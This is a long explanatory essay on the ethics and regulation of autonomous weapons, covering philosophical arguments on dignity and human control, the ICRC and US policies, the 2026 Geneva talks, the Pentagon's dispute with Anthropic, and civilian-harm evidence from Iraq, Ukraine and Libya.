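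He concedes that this works only if the drone itself does the killing. If it is a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and she can respect people whose identities she does not know. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there. When a soldier lays a mine, it is not yet determined who will step on it. Sparrow notes that the comparison might make people more uneasy about missiles and mines rather than less uneasy about robots. But anyone who accepts those weapons cannot reject autonomous ones merely because the officer does not know the victim.

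The more defenders of autonomous weapons praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it becomes for them to describe it as a mere tool for carrying out an officer's intentions. But Sparrow accepts that at least some planned weapons would have no agency at all. Present weapons do not form goals of their own, so the reply that a human kills by using the machine seems to succeed against this form of his argument when it is applied to them.

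Sparrow then falls back on convention, arguing that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on what a society considers respectful. The laws of war allow a soldier to leave his enemy dying of burns, but forbid him to mutilate the corpse, which can no longer suffer. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill people. He takes it to show that most people think such killing treats a human being like vermin, and he considers this enough to justify a treaty.

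A defender might say that the rifleman dies in the same way whether a Hellfire missile comes from an autonomous drone, a Predator or a helicopter with a crew. Sparrow answers that if the drone is the officer's means of killing, people must judge the whole system, including how it chooses targets, not only the missile. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply also called *Robots and Respect*, call the moral distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". With Skerker, they add that weapons widely condemned as evil in themselves, such as poison gas, are cruel to their victims, but autonomous weapons need not be.

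An argument from convention also fails if the convention changes. Sparrow admits that people could get used to killer robots, as they got used to artillery and submarines, and that his objection would then lapse, though he suspects their outrage will grow instead. Conventions may also differ between countries, as the stronger support among Rosendorf's Chinese respondents suggests. If respect depended on local opinion, using the same drone could be an insult to soldiers from some countries but not others.

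### Whether anyone can write moral judgement as rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a computer to follow. Moral rules have exceptions, and it takes judgement to see when an exception applies. Suppose a drone has orders to attack anyone who picks up a weapon, and a boy picks up his dead father's rifle so that he can carry the body home. An engineer could add an exception for children, but it would also protect a fifteen-year-old firing on a patrol.

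Sparrow similarly objects that Arkin's ethical governor assumes ethics consists of clear rules with a fixed order of priority. A rule that separates murder from lawful killing does not explain why murder is a great evil. Programmers would also have to decide whose ethics to encode. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, points out that Kant's absolute prohibitions, the utilitarian weighing of costs and benefits, and the just war tradition produce very different criteria.

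MacIntosh (2016) takes the opposite view in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, arguing that the values behind the rule of law require people to automate it, including, by implication, the law of war. One attraction of this position is consistency, because officials with discretion can favour their friends as well as show mercy.

Another reply is that a machine might learn good judgement from examples, even if nobody could write that judgement down. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because people with good judgement would have to supply the examples, and the machine could still learn the wrong lesson from them, as with the farm lorry under a tarpaulin.

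Purves and colleagues also distinguish moral misjudgement from factual mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, and practical ones, such as reacting a moment too late. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks soldiers make 20 factual, 5 moral and 10 practical mistakes, while a machine makes 8 factual, 10 moral and 2 practical ones. The machine has worse moral judgement but makes 20 mistakes in total, compared with the soldiers' 35. If a machine's decisions always matched those of a good officer, the objection about rules would lose its practical force.

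### Acting for the right reasons

Another objection from Purves and colleagues would apply even to a machine that always decided correctly. On the accounts they favour, acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which they think a machine lacks. To show why reasons matter, they imagine a racist who joins a just war because he longs to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He attacks only lawful targets, yet people find his conduct disturbing. They also consider a sociopath who obeys every rule but is unmoved by moral reasons. They think a machine is like him, and that an army should not want such fighters.

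Armies already contain men who kill from hatred. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Writing with Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later conceded that their objection "cuts both ways", since a concern with motives would favour machines if most soldiers killed from evil motives. The 2015 article distinguishes an army that fails to screen out a few sociopaths from one that deploys them as a policy. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that a machine's lack of motives is as bad as the racist's hatred.

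The example may also show more about the racist's character than about whether the killing was wrong. People would think badly of him and want him out of the army, but it is harder to say that his lawful shot wronged its victim more than an identical shot by the decent soldier beside him. And if the drone is only a tool, the officer who launches it can act for the right reasons, just as a gunner can.

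Purves and colleagues think there is a strong reason against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but that it could be outweighed if the machines did significantly better than soldiers. For example, they accept that a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would be worse than an ordinary mine in one respect, because it would choose whom to kill without the right reasons, but better at sparing civilians.

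### Bearing the weight of killing

Several of these arguments rest on the idea that when a person is killed, someone should feel the weight of having killed him. Skerker and colleagues describe a soldier who needs a quiet moment afterwards, or who feels what the philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret, the distress of having caused harm without being at fault. An officer who launches missiles from a submarine can feel this even though he never sees the people he kills. Riesen counted it as a benefit of autonomous weapons that they spare soldiers such burdens. On the opposing view, a soldier who feels this burden acknowledges that the victim was a person, and may find the next decision to kill harder.

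Heyns thought that bearing the weight of decisions to kill restrained whole societies. He noted that leaders who had personally made the central military decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations. This is weak evidence, because people also made the decisions to kill in the First World War, and bearing that weight did not prevent the Second World War.

People could still bear some of the burden even if an operator did not choose every target. Heyns mentioned a proposal to make people review the recordings of every killing, whoever the victim was. An officer who had to watch a recording of the rifleman's death before launching another drone might be more reluctant to launch it, although the review would come too late to save the rifleman. Bellaby thinks it unjust to place that burden on operators who cannot control what a learning weapon does.

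Human control does not guarantee that anyone feels the weight of killing. Skerker and colleagues grant that experienced soldiers may kill without much emotion, so they require only that the killer be capable of feeling that weight. This capacity protects the victim very little if the killer seldom exercises it.

### Weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at things

None of these arguments applies to every autonomous weapon. Using a Phalanx gun to destroy an incoming missile over open sea disrespects no one, because the target is not a person.

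| Argument | What it condemns | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity (Heyns and Asaro) | Any weapon that decides by itself to kill a person | Weapons that attack only unoccupied objects |
| Agreement between soldiers (Skerker and colleagues) | Weapons sophisticated enough to count as choosing human targets | Simple weapons that are only a human's means of killing |
| Respect, with the robot as killer (Sparrow) | Weapons with enough agency to come between the officer and the people killed | Weapons with no agency |
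| Respect as convention (Sparrow) | Weapons whose use against people the public finds degrading | Weapons the public has come to accept |
| Moral judgement as rules (Purves and colleagues) | Any weapon left to make a moral judgement, even about bystanders near an empty truck | Weapons used where no such judgement arises |
| Right reasons (Purves and colleagues) | Weapons that choose whom to kill, unless the benefits outweigh the objection | Ordinary mines and weapons aimed only at objects |

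The objection about rules applies most broadly, because even an attack on an object can endanger people. Purves and colleagues also considered whether driverless cars would be wrong by the same reasoning.

Some proposed bans are broader than these arguments can support. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* invokes human dignity, and the organisation coordinates a campaign to ban the development, production and use of all fully autonomous weapons. A ban that included guns firing only at missiles would need another justification, such as the difficulty of checking what a gun's software will attack.

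The exemption for objects covers fewer attacks than it seems to. Sparrow thinks machines may be able to identify tanks, ships and aircraft reliably in restricted areas, but most of these have crews. A drone sent to destroy an ammunition truck will usually kill the driver too, and his death raises the same objections as the rifleman's.

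## The case for keeping humans in control of force

Some people would let a machine choose what to attack as long as humans keep enough control over how it is used. They want people to understand, limit and answer for a weapon's use of force, not just switch the weapon on. The disarmament group Article 36 popularised the term "meaningful human control" for this standard in 2013. People can support the standard without deciding whether a death chosen by a machine insults the victim's dignity.

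Governments could easily endorse "meaningful human control" because nobody had said exactly what it required. A navy and a campaigner for a ban might both favour it and still disagree about every weapon the navy has. Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands then tried to define it precisely enough for engineers to use.

### Two conditions for control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, because the weapon can't fire without him, but he knows too little to judge whether it should fire.

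One account of human control builds on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for what they do when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia, for example, may see someone in the street who needs help and agree that he ought to go, yet be unable to leave the house because fear controls what he does. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

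Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and they set two conditions, both of which are necessary for control:

- **Tracking.** The weapon and its operators, taken together, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind the weapon, and to the relevant facts where it operates.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the weapon must be in a position to understand what it can do, and that others may justifiably hold that person to account for its effects.

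Tracking depends on what the weapon would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. Software that recognises military trucks by their canvas covers has the same flaw, however good its record so far.

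Drunk driving is a familiar example of tracing. The driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. Similarly, an officer who cannot recall a weapon may have been in control if she understood what she was doing when she launched it. But the same person must have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. If the programmers know the software's weaknesses but assume the commander is responsible for its use, and the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the software, nobody has both.

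A weapon can meet both conditions and still be used for a massacre. An officer who knows that her drone cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and sends it to a crowded market anyway, controls it in this sense. The standard ensures that someone is responsible for the crime, but it does not prevent it. The tracking condition also leaves open how reliable the weapon must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that people may need to set a reasonable threshold, so they face the same problem as Simpson and Müller with their tolerance level.

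### An hour over farmland

Suppose again that a captain sends an autonomous drone to attack military trucks in a ten-kilometre square of farmland for one hour. To apply the tracking condition, she should ask what the drone would do in different circumstances. Would it leave a grain lorry alone? Would it wait if thirty farm workers sat down beside an ammunition truck? Would it hold its fire if the driver got out with his hands up? If the testers counted only vehicles that the drone had misidentified, an error rate of one in 500 is relevant only to the first question.

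The captain's reasons may change too. If headquarters agrees to a ceasefire after twenty minutes, she no longer has any reason to attack the trucks. A drone that cannot receive a recall order will go on attacking them.

The time limit matters because other vehicles can enter the square after the drone is launched. Even if the captain could establish that every vehicle there was military at launch, a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cross the square in 12 minutes, and any lorry within 50 kilometres can reach it before the hour is up. She would therefore need to know about the traffic across a region more than 100 kilometres wide. If she cut the mission to five minutes, she would need to consider only vehicles within about four kilometres of the square.

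Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded in 2018 that a robot able to start attacks without supervision in an "unstructured environment", such as a modern battlefield, would not be under meaningful human control. But people can simplify the environment as well as improve the machine. A driverless car that is bad at avoiding cyclists may be safe in a lane closed to them. Similarly, a drone hunting warships where no civilian ships remain has far less to recognise than one flying over a farm road.

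To meet the tracing condition, the captain must know roughly how often the drone makes mistakes and in what conditions its engineers tested it. She must also accept that a victim's family may rightly blame her. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, has listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can operate lawfully in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with it and whether the general's staff could switch it off at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can weigh all this merely because official procedures require it.

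On this account, the farmland mission probably fails the tracking condition, even if the captain is well trained. A five-minute mission with the same drone over a fenced army depot might pass if she could recall it. Himmelreich would hold her responsible for the risk she took in either case, but meaningful human control is a stricter test that she can apply before anyone dies.

### When approving every shot is too slow

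Asaro and the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a human must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. Armed forces object that this is sometimes too slow. Suppose 60 attack drones reach an airbase within two minutes, and three operators each need ten seconds to inspect a target and approve a shot. They can deal with 36 drones, and the other 24 get through. If the operators take five seconds instead, they have time for all 60, but they will do little more than approve each shot when prompted.

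The best reply to this objection is that people can control the guns by limiting their targets, where they fire and for how long. The base commander could tell her own pilots to stay away, then let the guns fire only at small aircraft within three kilometres of the fence until the raid ends. She would then be making one decision about the whole raid, with more thought than an operator could give to any single drone.

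The legal researcher Mark Roorda argues that armies can keep control in this way by following NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person need not be involved at the moment of attack, but they think Roorda is too confident that present procedures will be enough for every future weapon. Governments have accepted the general idea. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Geneva expert group agreed in 2023 that states should train operators and limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

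Preset limits on what a weapon may attack, and where and when, work well at an airbase because almost anything that fits the target description is an attacker. They work badly in farmland, where many innocent vehicles fit the description, but a drone pilot following a truck usually has time to decide for herself. So in many cases where an attack is too fast for a human to approve the response, people can still control the weapon by setting limits beforehand. An exception is a robot entering a house where a gunman may fire within a second and a child may be hiding in the same room. There is no time to ask an operator, and no limit on place or time will separate the gunman from the child.

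### The Red Cross proposal and the American standard

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty to make such limits compulsory. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper from June 2026, proposes that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, states would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

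The case for protecting people from autonomous weapons is partly practical. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police might use such weapons and that armed groups might acquire them. Its proposed ban would cover anything "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to that of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines.

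The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can become lawful targets because of their location, purpose or use, all of which can change. An army may borrow a civilian bus to move soldiers and return it the next morning. A drone still set to attack that bus would then be targeting a bus full of civilians.

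The United States has no comparable list of forbidden weapons. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. American diplomats told the Geneva experts in 2018 that judgement matters more than control, because an operator who controls every shot may still approve strikes by reflex. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make much the same criticism of the human who only presses a button.

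The directive requires more than the word "appropriate" suggests. Engineers must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its users' intentions, or else break off or seek further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Supervised guns that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks do not need this approval.

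| Weapon and use | Red Cross proposal | US directive (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun firing at incoming missiles | Allows it within limits | Allows it, without senior review if the crew supervise it |
| Drone attacking any enemy rifleman it finds | Prohibits it | Allows it after testing and senior review |
| Drone attacking military trucks | Allows it if its effects are predictable and its use is limited | Allows it after testing and senior review |
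| Drone attacking farm lorries that the enemy has borrowed | Prohibits it | Allows it after testing and senior review, if the lorries are lawful targets |
| Weapon whose choice of targets its users cannot predict | Prohibits it | Should reject it at the testing stage |

The American standard can be adapted to new weapons and unusual missions, but the government that wants to use a weapon also decides how much human judgement is appropriate, and outsiders would find it hard to show that it had chosen wrongly. The ICRC's rules would be easier for soldiers to learn, and other states could more easily complain when somebody broke them.

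The ICRC's rules also have drawbacks. They would forbid a robot to fire at advancing infantry without an operator's approval, even if jamming had cut its radio link and it was protecting soldiers carrying their wounded. They would also protect a rifleman from an autonomous drone but not the driver of a military truck. This distinction makes more sense as a way to avoid mistakes than as a way to stop machines from choosing which people die.

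### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its fourth protocol banned blinding laser weapons before armies used them widely. But its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, outlined them the following week, according to an automatic transcript on the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* page. The elements describe the weapons and affirm that the law of armed conflict applies to them. They require control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with that law. They also cover responsibility and ways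 to reduce risks at each stage from a weapon's development to its use. The group did not decide whether any of this should become a treaty.

The word "meaningful" had lost support by then. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that a draft discussed in March called for context-appropriate human judgement and control. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a meeting held alongside the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

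States removed several provisions while negotiating the text. The ICRC complained that the July draft did not ban targeting people and had dropped an earlier rule limiting the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, the chair explained that he deleted another paragraph on 3 September because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. After the text was adopted, Austria said that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how humans should exercise control.

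States also interpret the agreement differently. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record on the last day that control and human judgement did not create a new legal standard or require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose its form. A government can therefore endorse the elements without changing any weapon it owns. In this respect the outcome is closer to the American standard than to the ICRC's proposal, although the elements give states a common text they can use to argue for more.

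### What the Review Conference decided

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's Review Conference in November would turn the elements into binding rules. By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign for a ban. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol within one year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed binding negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

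After talks that ran past four in the morning on 21 November, the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and allowed them to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

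According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections also forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings that week. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

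The opponents had given some of their reasons at the United Nations meeting in September. Russia said that existing law already covers these weapons, that nobody had made a convincing case for further limits, and that the weapons could reduce harm. The United States wanted countries to do more work on how existing law applies and to share their national practices. India also preferred further discussion to a quick treaty, and warned against stigmatising the technology or impeding legitimate research. Austria replied that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way.

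Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever weapon an army uses. But it sets no specific limits on how long a drone may search for targets unsupervised or how large an area it may cover, and armies that agree about the law may choose very different limits. A treaty could set common ones, although compliance would be hard to check. An inspector who examines a drone in a hangar may be unable to tell whether its software will require human approval to fire in battle. Records of each mission's area, duration and targets would be better evidence, but few armies would willingly show them to an enemy.

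States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would not need the consent of the United States or Russia, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined. South Africa and India both warned against moving the talks, though South Africa wants to negotiate a binding treaty.

### American policy and the Anthropic dispute

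American military planning is moving ahead of the talks. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisions AI systems that start actions while humans monitor them. This is compatible with Directive 3000.09, which already permits weapons with a human on the loop. Whether the people monitoring would have meaningful control depends on what they can see, how much time they have and whether they can stop an attack. The directive may change, since an order in June 2026 called for an update within 90 days.

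The Pentagon is planning a separate Autonomous Warfare Command. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced it on 30 September, and an internal memo two months later set 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its approved mission is to help the armed forces and industry build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if legislation does not come. Despite its name, the command could spend much of its money on remotely operated drones, though the more drones the armed forces have, the harder it will be to supply an operator for each.

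Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which supplies it with the Claude AI models, over who should set limits on their military use. Anthropic refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its officials argued that the law and the government's own policies already restrained it, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations.

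Each side has a point under the tracing condition, because a model's developers may know its weaknesses better than any general, but the military answers for the attack. If the developers stay silent about those weaknesses, or the military ignores them, nobody may have both the knowledge and the responsibility that control requires. Developers can act on what they know by insisting on a contract clause, but the clause binds only their own company, and the Pentagon can buy from another.

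The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither court had to decide whether an AI model should be allowed to select human targets to kill.

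## Whether machines would harm fewer civilians than human soldiers

Arkin and his critics disagree partly about a factual question, whether autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. If they would, anyone who wants to ban them has to explain why the additional deaths under a ban are worth accepting. Arkin's own argument counts against using the weapons if they would kill more.

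In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin expects robots to obey the law of war better than soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow situations. He admits that engineers still have to work out how robots can tell targets apart and recognise fighters who are out of action. He also supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards. In a 2017 paper for UNODA, he wrote that ethical software was probably a decade or two away from use on the battlefield.

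### Deaths per objective

The fairest way to compare human soldiers with machines is by the number of civilians each kills, in similar conditions, for each lawful objective achieved, such as destroying an ammunition depot. A simple count of deaths would favour whichever did less fighting. Deaths in massacres should be included, even though massacres achieve no lawful objective, because preventing them is a large part of what Arkin hopes for.

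The conditions have to be similar because armies will probably send machines where the work is easiest. Suppose machines and soldiers each achieve 100 objectives:

| Place | Machines | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Countryside | 90 objectives, 9 civilians killed | 20 objectives, 1 civilian killed |
| Towns | 10 objectives, 10 civilians killed | 80 objectives, 40 civilians killed |
| Total | 100 objectives, 19 civilians killed | 100 objectives, 41 civilians killed |

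Overall, the machines kill fewer than half as many civilians as human soldiers do, but only because the army kept most of the machines out of towns. In both towns and the countryside, the machines kill twice as many civilians per objective.

Researchers would need to compare the machines with remote operators as well as infantry, since a remote operator has no more reason than a machine to fire in self-defence. A lower rate of civilian deaths per objective also does not guarantee fewer deaths overall. If machines halve that rate but are so cheap that the army attacks three times as many objectives, civilian deaths rise by half.

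### What American soldiers admitted in Iraq

Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey as evidence that it is unrealistic to expect many soldiers to obey the law strictly in combat. The survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq and was the first in its series to include questions about ethics (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*).

*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 37 per cent of soldiers said they had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces, 13 per cent had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed private property, and 6 per cent had unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant. Six per cent said that members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement, the orders on when they may use force, to accomplish the mission. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases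 Mental Health Assessment Findings* reports that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

Published accounts of the survey disagree about how many soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Warner and colleagues give 44 per cent, but Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, lists 55 per cent for soldiers and 40 per cent for marines. On either figure, at least 45 per cent of soldiers did not say they would report it, although some may have been undecided. The army announced that about 10 per cent of troops had mistreated noncombatants, which it defined as needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 13 per cent of soldiers who admitted to just one of these acts, damaging property.

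The survey is a weak measure of unlawful killing because its questions about soldiers' own conduct covered insults, property and blows, but not killing. Officials said they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat (Jelinek, 2007, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*). The army repeated the questions in 2007 and got broadly similar answers. In its report on that survey, Mental Health Advisory Team V (2008) warned that nobody had validated the ethics questions and that local leaders and medical staff had picked the participants, so the results could not show how common misconduct was in the army as a whole. Soldiers may also have hidden misconduct even though they answered anonymously.

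The surveys are more useful for explaining why soldiers misbehave. In 2007, after adjustment for differences such as rank and time in Iraq, 19 per cent of soldiers who screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress reported damaging property unnecessarily, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Warner and colleagues studied one brigade and found that the frequency and intensity of combat best predicted misconduct, and that post-traumatic stress did not predict it once they accounted for combat. This supports Arkin's suggestion that fighting itself makes soldiers behave worse, an effect machines would avoid because they do not grow angrier after an ambush.

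But armies can also improve soldiers' conduct. Officers in that brigade held training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, using clips from films such as *Platoon* to discuss how to treat civilians. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of the soldiers surveyed admitted damaging property unnecessarily. Three months afterwards, 5 per cent of a new sample did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The researchers had no untrained group for comparison, and violence in Iraq had fallen between the two surveys, so the training may explain only part of the change. Still, anyone testing a machine should compare it with well-trained soldiers, who are harder to outperform.

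### Drone pilots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives reason to doubt that keeping soldiers safer is enough to protect civilians, even if fear is a major reason why soldiers harm them. Drone pilots work from a safer distance, yet short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, according to United Nations figures in Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Russian attacks on Ukrainian-controlled territory accounted for 89 per cent of these casualties.

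The monthly numbers have since risen. Short-range drones killed 52 civilians and injured 222 in February 2026, and killed 64 and injured 539 in May, according to UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). In July they killed 111 and injured 710, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). Those deaths were about a quarter of the civilian deaths that UN monitors recorded in Ukraine that month.

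Most of these drones probably had human pilots. Oleniak reports in *Russia increasingly attacks Ukrainian civilians with drones* that first-person-view drones, which send live video to their operators, caused most of the harm in the UN's 2025 study. According to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*, the UN also documented operators deliberately attacking people driving private cars, cycling or walking outdoors.

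A better sensor would not have prevented those deliberate attacks, because the pilots could already see whom they were attacking. Arkin could reply that a machine would never chase a cyclist out of cruelty. That is true, but a commander who wants to terrorise a town could set the machine to attack every vehicle on the roads there, and it would not refuse.

These figures do not give a rate either, because the UN counts casualties but not the drones each army launched or the lawful objectives they achieved. The rise in 2026 could therefore reflect more flights, less care or both.

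### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of a machine choosing to attack people comes from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described an offensive by forces allied with the Tripoli government against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the passage in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. The panel added that users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data connection to an operator.

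The panel's account does not establish that the drone hunted down and killed people on its own, though news reports soon described this as the first time a robot had done so. According to a commentary reproduced by the ICRC, a user can fly the Kargu-2 by hand or let it steer itself by machine vision. The panel did not describe a particular attack in which the drone chose its victim. It wrote that Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties, but they were under attack from several kinds of weapon. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) therefore calls the episode a "possible use" and notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. According to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, the manufacturer denied that the drone could carry out autonomous strikes, though it had an obvious interest in doing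 so.

Even a confirmed killing by an autonomous weapon would be poor evidence of how well it can tell fighters from civilians. Software that can hit a military convoy on a desert road may still be unable to pick out a fighter in a market, and one incident is not enough to estimate how often a weapon makes mistakes.

### Drones that steer themselves in Ukraine

Ukraine has far more experience with autonomous terminal guidance, software that steers a drone onto a target its pilot has already marked, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract.

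Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The figure did not come from a controlled trial, and results presumably vary with the weather, the software and the amount of jamming. But a large improvement is plausible because jamming near the target causes many misses.

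Better steering could spare some civilians, since a drone that loses its signal may crash into a house. But the software can also endanger civilians if it loses a truck behind a row of trees and follows a car that comes out the other side. In both cases a person chose the original target, and even a perfect guidance system would hit an ambulance if the pilot marked one. The hit rate therefore measures how well the machine steers rather than how well it distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

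Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that Russia was using a drone called the V2U that could search for and select targets by itself. Without a record of what these drones attacked, the report is evidence only of what they can do. The UN's monthly casualty figures for 2026 do not show how many civilians such drones harmed, because they put all short-range drones in one category, regardless of how they are guided.

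### Why distinction is hard for a sensor

From 200 metres away, a drone camera with a 40-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide captures a strip of ground about 145 metres across. A metre-long rifle spans four or five pixels, and a hoe about six. The drone can fly closer, but even a perfect image would not be enough to identify a lawful target, because the law protects people according to what they are doing as well as what they look like.

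A man lying still in a field may be asleep, wounded, dead or aiming a rifle. The law allows an attack on a sleeping soldier but not on one whose wounds have put him out of action, and a thermal camera may show the same warm shape for both. Soldiers have no single agreed gesture for surrender. They may raise their hands, wave a shirt or walk towards the drone, though walking towards it could also look like an attack. A civilian digging a hole in a road at night may be mending a pipe, or he may be burying a bomb, in which case he loses his legal protection from attack while he does it.

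Enemies will also try to fool the software. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes how eight American marines tested a system that engineers had trained to detect people by having it watch marines walk around. All eight reached it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The law permits such camouflage but forbids soldiers to kill by pretending to surrender or to be civilians. If fighters learn that a drone spares anyone holding a white cloth, some will use one to fake surrender, despite the law. The drone's owners may then remove the exemption, and people who really are surrendering will die.

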